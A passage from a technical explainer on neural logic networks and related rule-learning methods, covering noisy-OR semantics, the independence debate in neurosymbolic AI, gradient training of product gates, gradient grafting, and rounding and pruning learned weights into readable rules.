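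A network can sometimes avoid the error by learning rules that never fire together. For the class "green ball that is heavy or bouncy", the rules "heavy ball" and "bouncy ball that is not heavy", each with a bias of 0.5, give the correct 0.5 in every case. However, the second rule needs the extra condition "not heavy", which isn't part of the natural definition.

Perreault and colleagues themselves abandon multiplication when they remove redundant rules. In this step, they estimate how often two rules fire on the same example. With multiplication, a rule that fires with probability 0.8 would have an overlap of only 0.64 with itself, so it would not count as covering its own examples. They instead use the square root of the product, capped at the first rule's own value, which gives 0.8.

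### Beliefs about a definition, or frequencies

The noisy-OR formula behind the OR gate comes from Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows. The noisy-OR, which Judea Pearl helped to establish, replaces the table with one probability q per cause, the probability that the cause produces the effect when present. *Canonical Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule: the probability that the effect is absent is the product of 1 − q over the causes that are present. The leaky version, associated with Max Henrion, adds a cause that is always present and stands for everything the model leaves out. With q as the weight and the leak as the bias o, the leaky noisy-OR is the same as the NLN's OR gate for inputs of 0 and 1.

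But a strength of 0.8 in a noisy-OR means that the cause produces the effect in 80 per cent of cases, whereas a weight of 0.8 in an NLN means 80 per cent confidence that the condition is sufficient in every case.

Psychologists have used the causal reading to describe how people judge causes. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 2013) showed that Patricia Cheng's theory of these judgements tacitly relies on a noisy-OR for causes that promote an effect and a noisy-AND for causes that inhibit it. A negative weight in the NLN's AND gate acts arithmetically like an inhibitor, because its condition, when present, multiplies the output by 1 − |Aⱼ|. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) fitted a leaky noisy-OR with two causes to the judgements of language models, again treating the parameters as causal strengths.

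If a weight is a belief about a condition's role, a single correctly labelled counterexample should settle that role, because it is the same for all examples. Suppose an AND gate for "green ball" has correct weights on "green" and "ball", no bias, and a mistaken weight of 0.5 on "heavy". The next training example is a green ball that is not heavy, labelled "green ball". Perreault and colleagues note that such an object makes it impossible for heaviness to be necessary, but they do not apply the point to training. If the weight on "heavy" were a belief, it would drop to 0 at once.

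Gradient descent only lowers A, the weight on "heavy". The gate returns 1 − A for this ball, so the squared error is A² and its slope is 2A. With a step size of 0.1, each counterexample multiplies the weight by 0.8. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after one counterexample and is still about 0.05 after ten. A different step size would produce a different weight from the same evidence.

The belief reading also gives different probabilities for groups of examples. If heaviness is necessary with probability 0.5, then ten light green balls all fall under the concept with probability 0.5, because all ten depend on the same fact. If each ball independently had a 0.5 chance, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Training adds up the error on each example separately, so it doesn't reward the network for treating heaviness's role as a single fact shared by all the examples.

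Training rewards matching frequencies. Suppose every heavy green ball belongs to a class but only 70 per cent of the light ones do. With the other weights fixed, the squared error is smallest when the weight on "heavy" is 0.3, which is the share of light green balls outside the class. This number is correct as a frequency, but if the labels are correct it makes no sense as a degree of belief that heaviness is necessary, since the light members of the class have already ruled that out. This argument goes beyond what Perreault and colleagues claim, but it agrees with their remark that the output with the smallest squared error is the true probability of the class given the recorded features.

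Training cannot always separate a belief from a frequency. If a rule feeds only one class, its bias a and its weight O in the OR gate affect the output only through their product, so a rule with a = 1 and O = 0.8 gives the same output as one with a = 0.8 and O = 1. Under the theory, the first is a perfect rule that the learner isn't sure about, and the second is a rule that certainly belongs in the definition but holds 80 per cent of the time. Rounding removes this ambiguity by setting O to 0 or 1, so that only the bias represents the frequency.

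After rounding, Perreault and colleagues reset the biases by counting. The bias of a rule becomes the share of its covered examples that belong to the class, and o becomes the same share for the examples that no rule covers. These numbers are frequencies, but combining them causes a small error. Suppose 80 per cent of the examples covered by one rule belong to the class, no other rule covers them, and o = 0.3. The gate returns 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86, but the observed frequency is 0.80.

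The reason is that the 80 per cent already includes members that would have belonged to the class without the rule. *Canonical Models* distinguishes Henrion's "compound" strengths for a leaky noisy-OR, which include the leak, from Díez's "net" strengths, which exclude it. The NLN's formula needs a net strength, here about 0.71, but the count gives a compound one. With o = 0.05 the output would be 0.81, so the error hardly matters when the rules cover nearly all of the class.

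### The dispute over independence in neurosymbolic learning

Researchers have argued over a similar assumption in neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. In a common design, a network takes an image and outputs a probability for each of several symbols, and a logical formula turns these into the probability of a label. Most such systems assume the symbols are independent given the image.

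In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) criticised this assumption with the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If the network gives the lamps independent probabilities r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg. Training can bring this to 1 only by making r or g zero, even if the image gives no reason to rule out either lamp. The network therefore cannot express "either red or green, with equal probability" while fully satisfying the rule. They proved that, for logical constraints in general, an independent model satisfies a constraint with probability 1 only if it assigns probability 0 or 1 to enough symbols to guarantee it. The solutions also tend to be disconnected, which makes training harder.

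Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the training examples instead. They represented the lamps by handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained an independent model on pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it. The model learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly without labels for individual digits. When they left out the pairs that broke the rule, as the 2024 analysis had done, the model always predicted that both lamps were off. They added that independent choices can still produce dependent concepts if logical rules connect them.

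*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), a rejoinder, uses a task where the labels do not determine the symbols. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether they differ. Swapping the names of the digits changes no answer, so a network can get every label right while getting every digit wrong. All 20 models that treated the digits as independent learned the labels, but 11 of them had the digits swapped. None could express doubt between the two readings, because giving each digit a probability of 0.5 spreads the probability over all four pairs, including those with equal digits, and makes both labels equally likely. A model with a separate output for each pair, trained with a suitable loss, gave a probability of 0.5 to each of the two valid pairs.

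The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2025 reply shows that a model that assumes independence can still learn when the examples are informative enough, and the rejoinder shows that such a model can't express certain kinds of doubt when they aren't. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a tutorial on these mistaken readings, accepts the second point and describes two methods that drop independence. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence a modelling choice. In their view, the negative results apply to any model that imposes it but not to neurosymbolic systems in general, because a system can link its symbols through shared causes.

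The traffic-light problem does not apply directly to the NLN, which trains on examples inside and outside each class and receives its input conditions ready-made. The missing colour is closer to another case in the rejoinder, where van Krieken and colleagues point out that independence also fails when part of the scene is hidden, for example when something blocks a self-driving car's view. Choosing different training examples cannot fix that problem, because the hidden fact is not in the input.

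A shared cause would fix the colour example with little extra computation. If one hidden variable for "green" fed both rules, the model would calculate the output only twice, once for each value of the variable, and average the results. With k such variables there are 2ᵏ cases, which is manageable for small k however many rules the network has. Marra and colleagues list other options between full independence and full tables, including sampling and methods that tighten upper and lower bounds on a probability for as long as computing time allows. Perreault and colleagues compared only the two extremes. Finding out which rules share a hidden cause remains an unsolved problem, since the data do not record it.

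### Causes and effects

The causal reading of the weights also requires that the conditions be causes. An NLN cannot establish this from a table of examples. Perreault and colleagues show that the same AND gate fits both the necessary causes of an effect and the necessary effects of a cause.

A fire needs fuel and a spark, so an AND gate for "fire" might have a weight of 1 on each. If an illness always produces a fever and a rash, an AND gate for the illness might also have a weight of 1 on each. The two gates have the same weights, but removing the fuel prevents the fire, while bringing down the fever does not cure the illness. The bias, a, also means something different in each gate. For the fire, it is the probability that the unrecorded ingredients, such as oxygen, are present. For the illness, it is the probability that a patient with both symptoms has this illness and not another one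 that causes them.

OR gates have the same ambiguity. Their conditions may be alternative causes of the concept or alternative effects of it. If they are effects, o is the probability that the concept is present even though none of its listed effects has appeared. The concept and its conditions may also be separate effects of a common cause.

This makes no difference for classification, because a fever can help identify an illness without causing it. Predicting the result of an intervention requires further assumptions about the direction of causality, as Perreault and colleagues acknowledge. Even knowing the direction may not be enough. Causality researchers also use the terms "probability of necessity" and "probability of sufficiency", but they mean what would happen if someone changed the cause. Galhotra and Halpern note that Pearl's approach generally gives only a range for these probabilities,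 and they get a single value by adding independence assumptions.

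## Training the gates by gradient descent

Perreault and colleagues start an NLN with random weights and train it with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size based on its recent gradients. Training is difficult because a soft gate multiplies many numbers below 1, so a small change in one of them may hardly change the result. To address this, researchers have tried better starting values, partial rounding, different gate formulas and a different output layer.

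### The loss

The NLN minimises the following quantity, averaged over the training examples:

loss = Σₖ (yₖ − ŷₖ)² + 0.1 × Σ_g max(0, 1 − S_g)² + 0.001 × Σ_g S_g

Here yₖ is 1 if the example belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₖ is the network's output for that class. S_g is the sum of the absolute values of gate g's weights, so weights of 0.3, -0.2 and 0.1 give S_g = 0.6.

Only the squared error, (yₖ − ŷₖ)², depends on the examples. The term with the coefficient 0.1 penalises nearly empty definitions. When training finds no useful conditions for a gate, the gate tends to become trivial, since an AND gate with no conditions is true of everything and an OR gate with none is true of nothing. The penalty is zero when a gate's weights add up to at least 1, the total for one fully included condition. For the gate with S = 0.6, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016, and training reduces it by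 increasing all the gate's weights equally.

The last term is an L1 penalty of 0.001 per unit of weight, which favours short definitions. With weights of 1, the penalty is 0.002 for "green ball" and 0.003 for "round green ball". Its slope is the same for small weights as for large ones, so it can push a useless weight all the way to 0. The slope of a penalty on squared weights would shrink along with the weight.

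Neither penalty favours a clear definition over a vague one. Ten conditions with weights of 0.1 each give S = 1, as does a single condition with a weight of 1. Only the squared error can distinguish these two definitions, and only if the examples include objects for which their outputs differ.

### Keeping the weights in range

Each weight must stay between 0 and 1. A weight of 1.3, for example, would make no sense as a probability and could make a factor negative. Payani and Fekri therefore train an unrestricted number w and compute the weight as sigmoid(cw), where c is a constant of at least 1. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, and it flattens near both. At a weight of 0.99, its slope is only about 4 per cent of the slope at 0.5, so gradient descent is slow to correct a weight that has wrongly moved close to 1.

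Perreault and colleagues instead constrain the minimisation so that the weights of AND gates stay between -1 and 1, and the weights of OR gates and the biases stay between 0 and 1. A simple way to enforce these limits is to reset any weight that passes a limit to that limit. Weights can then reach exactly 0 or 1 during training.

### The gradient of an AND gate

An AND gate returns a × ∏ⱼ fⱼ, and the weight Aⱼ appears only in its own factor. If Aⱼ is positive, that factor is 1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ), which falls by 1 − cⱼ per unit of weight. Everything else in the product acts as a constant multiplier, so the gradient is

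∂output/∂Aⱼ = −a(1 − cⱼ) × ∏ₖ≠ⱼ fₖ

For a negative weight, the factor is 1 − |Aⱼ|cⱼ and the gradient is a × cⱼ × ∏ₖ≠ⱼ fₖ.

The earlier gate has weights of 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15 on "ball", "green" and "heavy", and the object has inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The gradient of the output with respect to the weight on "heavy" is −0.3 × 0.92 × 0.87 = −0.24. If the object falls under the concept, the output of 0.764 is 0.236 too low, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to the same weight is −2 × 0.236 × (−0.24) = 0.113. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 lowers this weight from 0.15 to about 0.139.

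Because of the factor 1 − cⱼ, a positive weight changes only on objects that may lack the condition. This fits what it means for a condition to be necessary, since we cannot learn from a heavy green ball whether green balls have to be heavy. Payani and Fekri point out that a weight can rise towards 1 only if the gate is wrongly active on some example without the condition. They add that a single layer will converge if every training batch contains such counterexamples and the steps are small enough.

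Each weight's gradient contains the product of the other factors, so a gate learns mainly from near misses. Suppose a rule has weights of 1 on "ball", "green" and "heavy", but the class contains all balls. A light red ball fails two of the rule's conditions. The gradient for "green" contains the factor for "heavy", and vice versa. Both factors are 0, so neither weight changes, although both are wrong. A light green ball fails only the "heavy" condition, so its gradient can correct that weight.

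In the full network, the gradient also passes through the OR gate, which multiplies it by (1 − o) × Oᵢ × ∏ₖ≠ᵢ (1 − Oₖrₖ) for a rule with output rᵢ and outgoing weight Oᵢ. The conditions of a rule with an outgoing weight of 0 therefore receive no gradient. A rule also receives no gradient from an example that another rule already covers with certainty.

### Why the gradients vanish

In an AND gate with 30 yes-or-no inputs, a = 1 and random weights between -1 and 1, each weight has an even chance of having the sign that makes its factor 1. Otherwise the factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The average factor is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the expected product of all 30 is 0.75³⁰, or about 0.0002. The gradient for one weight contains 29 of these factors, so it is about as small.

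Most gates have outputs below this average, because a few large outputs pull it up. The geometric mean, e⁻¹⁵ or about 0.0000003, better represents a typical gate. On a given example, only about one gate in 300 has an output above 0.01. Gates of this size occur in practice, as the chess data set that Perreault and colleagues use has 36 features. With 300 inputs, the expected product would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision.

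Adam partly compensates by taking larger steps for weights with small gradients. But it scales the total gradient, which includes the penalties. With 30 inputs, an outgoing weight of 0.5 and a condition that half the examples lack, the squared error contributes at most about 0.0001 to the gradient on average, while the sparsity penalty always contributes 0.001. At first, the penalty therefore shrinks most weights regardless of the examples. This eventually helps, because smaller weights give factors closer to 1. If 15 conditions fail and each has a weight of 0.1, the product is back up to 0.21. But by then the weights that started small have reached 0, and the others have survived largely by chance. This may be one reason Perreault and colleagues found the starting values so important.

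Perreault and colleagues cite van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen's analysis of fuzzy operators, which discusses vanishing gradients. Łukasiewicz logic would not solve the problem. Its AND starts at 1, subtracts a shortfall for each input below 1, and cuts off the result at 0, so the gradient is exactly 0 once the shortfalls add up to more than 1. A product gate with the same weights usually keeps a small gradient that training can still use.

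A logarithmic loss would remove part of the problem. For an object that belongs to the concept, −log(output) has a slope of −1/output, which is very large when the output is very small. In a single AND gate, this slope cancels the long product and leaves a slope of (1 − cⱼ)/fⱼ for a positive weight. For an object outside the concept, the loss is −log(1 − output), whose slope is only about 1 when the output is near 0, too small to cancel the long product.

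### Starting values

Payani and Fekri suggest keeping most factors near 1 from the start. For gates with many inputs, they set a small random selection of weights close to 1 and the rest to about 0.001. Thirty weights of 0.001 on absent conditions reduce the output by only 3 per cent. Each gate then starts as a different guess at a short rule. If all the weights started near 0, the gates would receive nearly the same gradients and tend to learn the same rule.

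Perreault and colleagues got their best results by drawing the initial weights uniformly from the whole range, which gives the network many different rules to refine. They started the biases at a = 1 and o = 0 because an AND gate's gradient is proportional to a and an OR gate's to 1 − o. Starting at a = 0.5 would halve gradients that are already small.

The OR gates also shorten the product that each AND gate computes. In tic-tac-toe, each rule has a small OR gate for every square, which can learn a group of values such as "X or empty". The AND gate receives one input per square, so its product has 9 factors instead of 27. For each measurement, a rule has a similar OR gate over 33 intervals. The intervals start evenly spaced and sharp enough that each value activates only one of them, so the rules begin with nearly yes-or-no inputs.

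Training moves the interval boundaries, but only objects near a boundary have much effect on where it moves. For example, with a boundary at 10 kilograms and a sharpness of 0.5, a small shift in the boundary changes the input for a 10-kilogram object about 40 times as much as the input for a 20-kilogram object. Sharper boundaries give cleaner inputs, but fewer objects are then close enough to help correct a misplaced boundary.

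### Replacing dead rules

Unhelpful rules soon stop learning. If a rule's bias a reaches 0, the rule never fires and its conditions receive no gradient. If its outgoing weights reach 0, the network's output no longer depends on the rule, so its conditions also stop changing. At the end of every epoch (one pass through the training examples), the NLN's training program gives these dead rules new random conditions, a bias of a = 1 and outgoing weights of 0.

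The replacement doesn't immediately change the network's predictions or squared error, because the outgoing weights are 0. A rule enters the OR gate through the term 1 − Oᵢrᵢ, which is 1 when Oᵢ = 0, whatever the rule's output rᵢ. The full loss does change, because the new conditions add to the sparsity penalty.

The new rule's outgoing weight learns first. Its gradient is proportional to rᵢ, so the weight rises if the rule fires on members of the class that other rules miss. Gradients reach the rule's conditions only after the weight has risen. But for the weight to rise, the benefit must exceed the sparsity penalty's slope of 0.001, and the output of a random rule with 30 inputs is usually too small for that. Most replacements probably stay dead and get new conditions after the next epoch. In effect, the program runs a random search alongside gradient descent, with up to 128 new attempts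 per epoch. In the ablation tests of Perreault and colleagues, the reset improved results consistently but only slightly.

### Random binarisation

In the paper that introduced the predecessor of the RRL, Wang and colleagues combined starting values that keep the factors near 1 with random binarisation, which rounds a randomly chosen share of the weights to 0 or 1 during training and leaves the others continuous. In their later comparisons, they tried shares between 70 and 95 per cent, as well as no rounding.

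Rounding some of the weights is meant to make the soft network behave like the fully rounded one that people will read. Suppose an AND gate has fifty stray weights of 0.05 on absent conditions, which reduce its output to 0.08. If the program rounds 90 per cent of them to 0, five remain and the output is 0.77. This is much closer to the output of the final rule, which ignores all fifty.

But some weights are still continuous at every step, so training never measures the error of the fully rounded network. Wang and colleagues concluded that in large networks the soft and rounded versions inevitably diverge. For their next system, the RRL, they changed both the gates and how they computed the gradient.

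### Gates that approach zero more slowly

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* keeps the product v of an AND gate's factors but returns a different function of it:

output = 1 / (1 − ln v)

The gate still returns 1 when v = 1, and its output falls towards 0 as v does, but much more slowly. A product of 0.0002 gives an output of about 0.1. The slope of this function is the squared output divided by v. Multiplying it by the gradient of the product cancels all the other factors and leaves

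−output² × (1 − cⱼ) / fⱼ

When an absent condition has a weight of 0.5 and the 29 other factors average 0.75, the original gate's gradient is −0.00024. The new gate's gradient is about −0.02, roughly 80 times as large.

However, the outputs are no longer probabilities. To avoid taking the logarithm of 0, the program adds a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹⁰, to each factor. A gate that lacks one fully required condition then returns about 0.04 instead of 0.

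The 2023 version also saves memory. A product gate needs a separate number for each combination of example, input and gate. With 32 examples, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 gates, that is 32 million numbers. Wang and colleagues replaced the product with a sum that a computer can calculate as one matrix multiplication. With the signs rearranged, the formula for an AND gate with weights wⱼ between 0 and 1 is

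output = 1 / (1 + s)^γ, where s = Σⱼ G(1 − cⱼ) × G(wⱼ) and G(x) = 1 / (1 − (αx)^β) − 1

The constants α, β and γ control the shape of the curve, and one recommended setting is 0.9, 3 and 3. G(0) is 0, so a condition adds nothing to the sum if its weight is 0 or if it is certainly present. G(1) is 2.69, so a single missing condition with a weight of 1 gives s = 7.2 and an output of 0.002.

Small weights have little effect on these gates. With fifty stray weights of 0.05 on absent conditions, the product gate returns 0.08, the 2021 gate 0.28 and the 2023 gate 0.96. But G is flat at 0, so a condition whose weight has reached exactly 0 gets no gradient and cannot return to the rule. The user also has to choose three more settings.

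### Gradient grafting

Even with better gates, the soft network and the rounded one can give different outputs. Suppose an object outside the concept lacks ten conditions, and a product gate has a weight of 0.4 on each of them. The soft gate returns 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so its error is close to 0. The RRL rounds weights at 0.5, which removes all ten conditions and leaves an empty AND that returns 1. Training on the soft output would barely correct this mistake.

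The rounded network has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a weight does not usually change how it rounds. A standard workaround in networks with yes-or-no weights is the straight-through estimator, which calculates the gate's gradient at the rounded weights and uses it to adjust the continuous ones. It works poorly here because, when all inputs and weights are 0 or 1, the gradient of a product gate is 0 unless every other factor is exactly 1, as with the light red ball. Wang and colleagues show that the gradients of their new gates are also close to 0 at most of these points.

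Gradient grafting takes half of the gradient from each network. At each step, the program calculates the output Ȳ with rounded weights and the output Ŷ with continuous weights θ, and then updates

θ ← θ − η × ∂L(Ȳ)/∂Ȳ × ∂Ŷ/∂θ

where L is the loss and η is the step size. The first derivative states how the output of the rounded network should change, and the second how the continuous weights affect the soft output. In the example with ten missing conditions, the rounded output is wrong by 1 and raising any of the ten weights would lower the soft output, so the update raises all of them.

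The combined expression is not, in general, the true gradient of either network's loss, so a small step may not reduce the error. For a single AND gate, the direction is still sensible because adding a condition can only lower the gate's output in both the soft and the rounded network. The direction is less reliable in deep networks, where the soft and rounded outputs differ more with each layer.

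In an example from Wang and colleagues, the soft and rounded outputs differ after a single layer. Two AND gates receive the inputs 1, 0 and 1. One gate has weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, which round to 1, 0 and 1. The other has weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, which round to 0, 1 and 0. The rounded outputs are 1 and 0, while the soft outputs are 0.994 and 0.147. If the next soft layer used 0.147 as its input, its own approximation could enlarge the error. In the 2023 method, hierarchical grafting, each soft layer therefore receives the rounded outputs of the layer below, and the program grafts the gradients at every layer.

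Both RRL papers compare the training methods by plotting training loss, on three data sets in 2021 and six in 2023. Grafting converged faster and more steadily than the alternatives on every data set. The straight-through estimator failed to converge. Random binarisation did not converge well, and neither did ProxQuant, which trains the continuous weights while pulling them towards whole numbers. In tests that varied the number of logical layers on two data sets, RRLs with four layers did not converge well with simple grafting. With hierarchical grafting, three layers reached a lower loss than one or two.

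The papers also report training RRLs with the original product gates. Even with grafting, these gates failed on a data set of phone-sensor readings with 561 features and on one of clothing images with 784. They worked on a Facebook data set with 4,714 features, because fewer than 30 are present in any one example. An absent condition gives a factor of 1 in an OR gate, so OR gates in the first layer kept usable gradients. AND gates with positive weights don't benefit in this way, because absent conditions shrink their product.

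These comparisons are good evidence that grafting helps an RRL fit the training examples better. But training loss does not measure how readable the rules are, and the tests used the RRL's own gates and output layer. Perreault and colleagues suggest using grafting and the modified gates in future NLNs, but NLNs have signed weights and a final OR gate, which could behave differently.

### The linear output layer

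An RRL has between one and four logical layers, each containing both AND and OR gates. Skip connections let a later layer use the outputs of an earlier one directly. The final linear layer adds a constant to each class's total of rule weights, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

This layer makes training easier because it takes a weighted sum of the rules, so the gradient for each rule is its weight, regardless of the other rules. In an OR gate, the gradient for a rule shrinks when other rules already cover the example.

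But a reader has to add up several rules to get an answer. Wang and colleagues trained a small RRL with six rules to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. Its F1 score is 87 per cent. One rule fires if a brain-scan measure called AV45 is above 1.222 and the volume of the entorhinal cortex is at most 3,874 cubic millimetres. This rule adds 0.80 to the score for Alzheimer's and subtracts 0.24 from the score against. The model also adds a constant of 0.40 to the score for Alzheimer's, so if no other rule fires, the scores are 1.20 for and -0.24 against. If the three rules that count against the disease also fire, the scores become 0.14 for and 0.89 against, and the prediction reverses.

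With six rules, a doctor can still do this sum by hand. With a weaker penalty on the weights, an RRL keeps many more rules, most with small weights that only slightly adjust the scores. Wang and colleagues recommend studying the rules with large weights first and the others gradually. That gives a fair summary of the model, but a close decision may depend on dozens of small weights the reader has not reached. On tic-tac-toe, where eight rules are enough, the RRLs that Perreault and colleagues trained needed more than 300 on average. They suspect the linear layer is the reason, because it lets training spread a decision over many small rules without having to find the real ones.

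## Turning trained weights into readable rules

An NLN ends in an OR gate, so readers don't have to add up scores. But training leaves it with fractional weights, which can't be read as a single definition. For example, an AND gate might have weights of 0.80, -0.65 and 0.15 on "ball", "green" and "heavy". If the size of each weight is the probability that its condition belongs in the definition, and a minus sign negates the condition, the gate mixes eight possible definitions, one for each way of keeping or dropping the three conditions. A gate with 27 weights mixes up to 134 million. The most likely of the eight is "ball that is not green", with a probability of 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.85, or about 44 per cent. "Ball" alone has 24 per cent, "not green" alone has 11, and the other five share the rest. Rounding the weights to 1, -1 and 0 leaves only "ball that is not green".

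Perreault and colleagues call this rounding "discretisation" and follow it with several clean-up steps. The network's layout, which they fix before training, also affects how readable the result is.

### A layout that people can read

Soft gates can form networks of any depth, but the core of an NLN has only two layers, an AND layer with negation and an OR layer without it. Gates in the first layer refer to input features, which usually mean something to the reader, but a gate in a deeper layer refers to concepts defined by other concepts, so the reader has to work through several definitions to find out when it fires. Adding layers also makes the vanishing gradients worse.

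Deeper networks can produce long formulas, though not always. In *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026) trained product gates with weights from -1 to 1 to predict which articles readers of a Danish newspaper would click on. Their network has hidden layers of 48, 32 and 16 gates, alternating between AND and OR layers. To read it, they drop every connection whose weight has an absolute value below a cutoff and treat the others as fully included. With a cutoff of 0.5, the formula contains 91 logical operators on average when the output gate is an AND, but only 13 when it is an OR, at almost the same accuracy.

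Some of the extracted conditions are also redundant. With a cutoff of 0.55, six conditions feed the final AND gate, and three of them are true of every article. One of these three requires an article to belong to a certain category, or not be between 30 minutes and an hour old, or not be more than a day old. No article can be in both age ranges, so every article passes. Two of the other three conditions are identical.

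The NLN turns a feature with several possible values, such as colour, into one yes-or-no input per value, and a small OR gate groups the values that have the same effect on a rule. One rule can then require "red or green", where plain ANDs would need a rule for each colour. A rule that combines two groups of four values replaces 16 plain ANDs. These small OR gates have no negation, so a group is true of every object only if it contains every value. They also have no bias, because the data include all the possible values.

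Measurements need another step. The NLN places S-shaped boundaries along the scale, AND gates combine them into intervals, and an OR gate in each rule selects the intervals that count. A rule that applies to very light and to moderately heavy objects might contain the condition

(mass < 0.1) OR (mass > 10 AND mass < 15)

This works well only if the boundaries are sharp. If both boundaries of the interval from 10 to 15 have a sharpness of 0.5, an object in the middle scores 0.78 on each boundary, so it scores only 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.60, for the interval. With a sharpness of 4, it scores almost exactly 1.

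During training, each rule is a separate module with its own AND gate and OR gates for the features. The rules share only the boundaries and intervals. If two rules shared the group "red or green", a change that helped one could damage the other. Separate modules also need fewer parameters. For categorical features, one group per rule is enough, because requiring both "red or green" and "green or blue" is the same as requiring "green". This equivalence is exact when the weights are whole numbers, but only approximate for measurements, because an interval never returns exactly 0 or 1. Perreault and colleagues still use one collection of intervals per rule because it is easier to read than several.

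In tic-tac-toe, each module has 27 weights for the contents of the squares, 9 weights in its AND gate, one bias and one outgoing weight, for a total of 38 parameters. With 128 modules and a bias for the class, the network has 4,865 parameters.

### Rounding one weight at a time

The quickest way to round is to set every weight with an absolute value above 0.5 to 1 or -1 and all others to 0. Wang and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced random binarisation. This method rounds each weight separately, regardless of their combined effect. In the earlier example of ten missing conditions with weights of 0.4, it removes all ten and leaves an empty AND gate, which is always active.

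Duplicate rules cause a similar problem in the OR layer. Suppose training produces two copies of a rule, each with an outgoing weight of 0.4. When the rule fires, the copies together give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, yet a cutoff of 0.5 deletes both. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which learns rules for predicting the next event in a sequence, deals with this by simplifying the network before rounding the output layer. The method merges rules that have the same conditions and drops rules that never fire on the data. It also drops conditions that another condition already implies, such as "heavier than 10 kilograms" in a rule that also requires "heavier than 15 kilograms".

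Perreault and colleagues instead check each rounding decision against the data. Their standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the last layer and work back towards the inputs.
2. Within a layer, take the weights in order of size, largest first, and skip those that are already 0.
3. Calculate the loss on all the training examples with the weight set to 0, and again with it set to 1 (or to -1 if it is negative).
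4. Keep the value with the lower loss and go on to the next weight.

The algorithm then applies the same procedure to the small OR gates for categories and measurements, one module at a time. It never turns a positive weight into a negative one, so it can drop "must be green" from a definition but not replace it with "must not be green".

This avoids the mistake with the ten conditions. Even if the algorithm has already set the weights of nine of them to 0, setting the tenth weight to 0 would raise the gate's output from 0 to 1 on an object outside the concept. That would make the loss much higher, so the algorithm keeps the tenth condition.

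The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never revisits that choice. It evaluates the first weights while the rest are still fractions, so a condition may look useless only because several partly included conditions together have the same effect. Later steps can remove unnecessary conditions but cannot restore a necessary one that was dropped.

Perreault and colleagues tried three other versions. One takes the smallest weights first. The additive version empties a whole layer and then puts conditions back, largest weight first, whenever this lowers the loss. The subtractive version rounds all non-zero weights in a layer up to 1 or down to -1 and then removes conditions, smallest weight first, whenever this lowers the loss.

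A network can also round its weights during training. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) does this in its OR layer, which treats any weight above 0 as 1 and all others as 0. The layer's single output unit counts the selected rules that fire and subtracts a constant between 0 and 1, so the result is positive when at least one of them fires. Each weight switches a rule on or off, and the training error already reflects the rules selected. The RRL's gradient grafting has a similar purpose.

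Whole-number weights are enough to make a product gate readable, but not every kind of gate. In Łukasiewicz networks, a neuron with weights of 1 on three inputs and a bias of -1 fires when at least two of the inputs are present, which is neither an AND nor an OR. Leandro splits such a neuron into a tree of two-input gates in every possible way and keeps the tree whose outputs are closest to the original. One candidate for this neuron is "(A or B) and C", which is wrong for one of the eight combinations of yes-or-no inputs, when A and B are present but C is not. The readable rule then only approximates the network, whereas a rounded product gate computes exactly the AND or OR that its weights describe.

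### Retraining and pruning

Training tunes the boundaries and biases to the unrounded weights, and rounding changes how the gates behave. Suppose a rule gives the condition "heavier than 10 kilograms" a weight of 0.6, and an object just below that boundary gets a value of 0.4. The condition's factor in the soft gate is 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64. Rounding the weight to 1 lowers the factor to 0.4. Perreault and colleagues therefore keep the rounded weights fixed and briefly retrain the boundaries, their sharpness and the biases.

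The next step is pruning, adapted from Payani and Fekri. Starting from the output layer, the program sets one weight at a time to 0 and measures the loss on the training examples. If the loss doesn't rise, the weight stays at 0. Otherwise, the program restores its old value. The program repeats these passes until nothing changes, because removing one rule or condition can make another unnecessary.

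Pruning favours the shorter of two equivalent definitions, so it cuts "round green ball" down to "green ball". But if every round object in the training data is a ball, the program could remove either "round" or "ball", and it keeps whichever it tests last. Only the definition with "round" would include a green orange, although both fit the training examples equally well.

Pruning can also leave more rules than the classification needs. If a member of the class lies near a boundary and its rule returns 0.8, the squared error is 0.04. A second, nearly identical rule raises the output to 0.96 and reduces the error to 0.0016. Removing this rule would increase the loss, so pruning keeps it, even though the prediction is correct without it. Perreault and colleagues give this explanation for the extra rules in a network that diagnoses chronic kidney disease. The network, built by merging five trained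 NLNs, kept 11 rules after pruning, although four of them classify all 400 patients correctly.

Rounding and pruning use all the training data, including the validation examples held out during training. Neither step uses the test examples, so the test scores remain a fair check on the finished rules.

### Setting the biases by coverage

With the conditions settled, Perreault and colleagues reset each rule's bias to the share of class members in its coverage, the set of training examples on which it fires. Since a rule can fire to a degree, they add up its outputs instead of counting examples:

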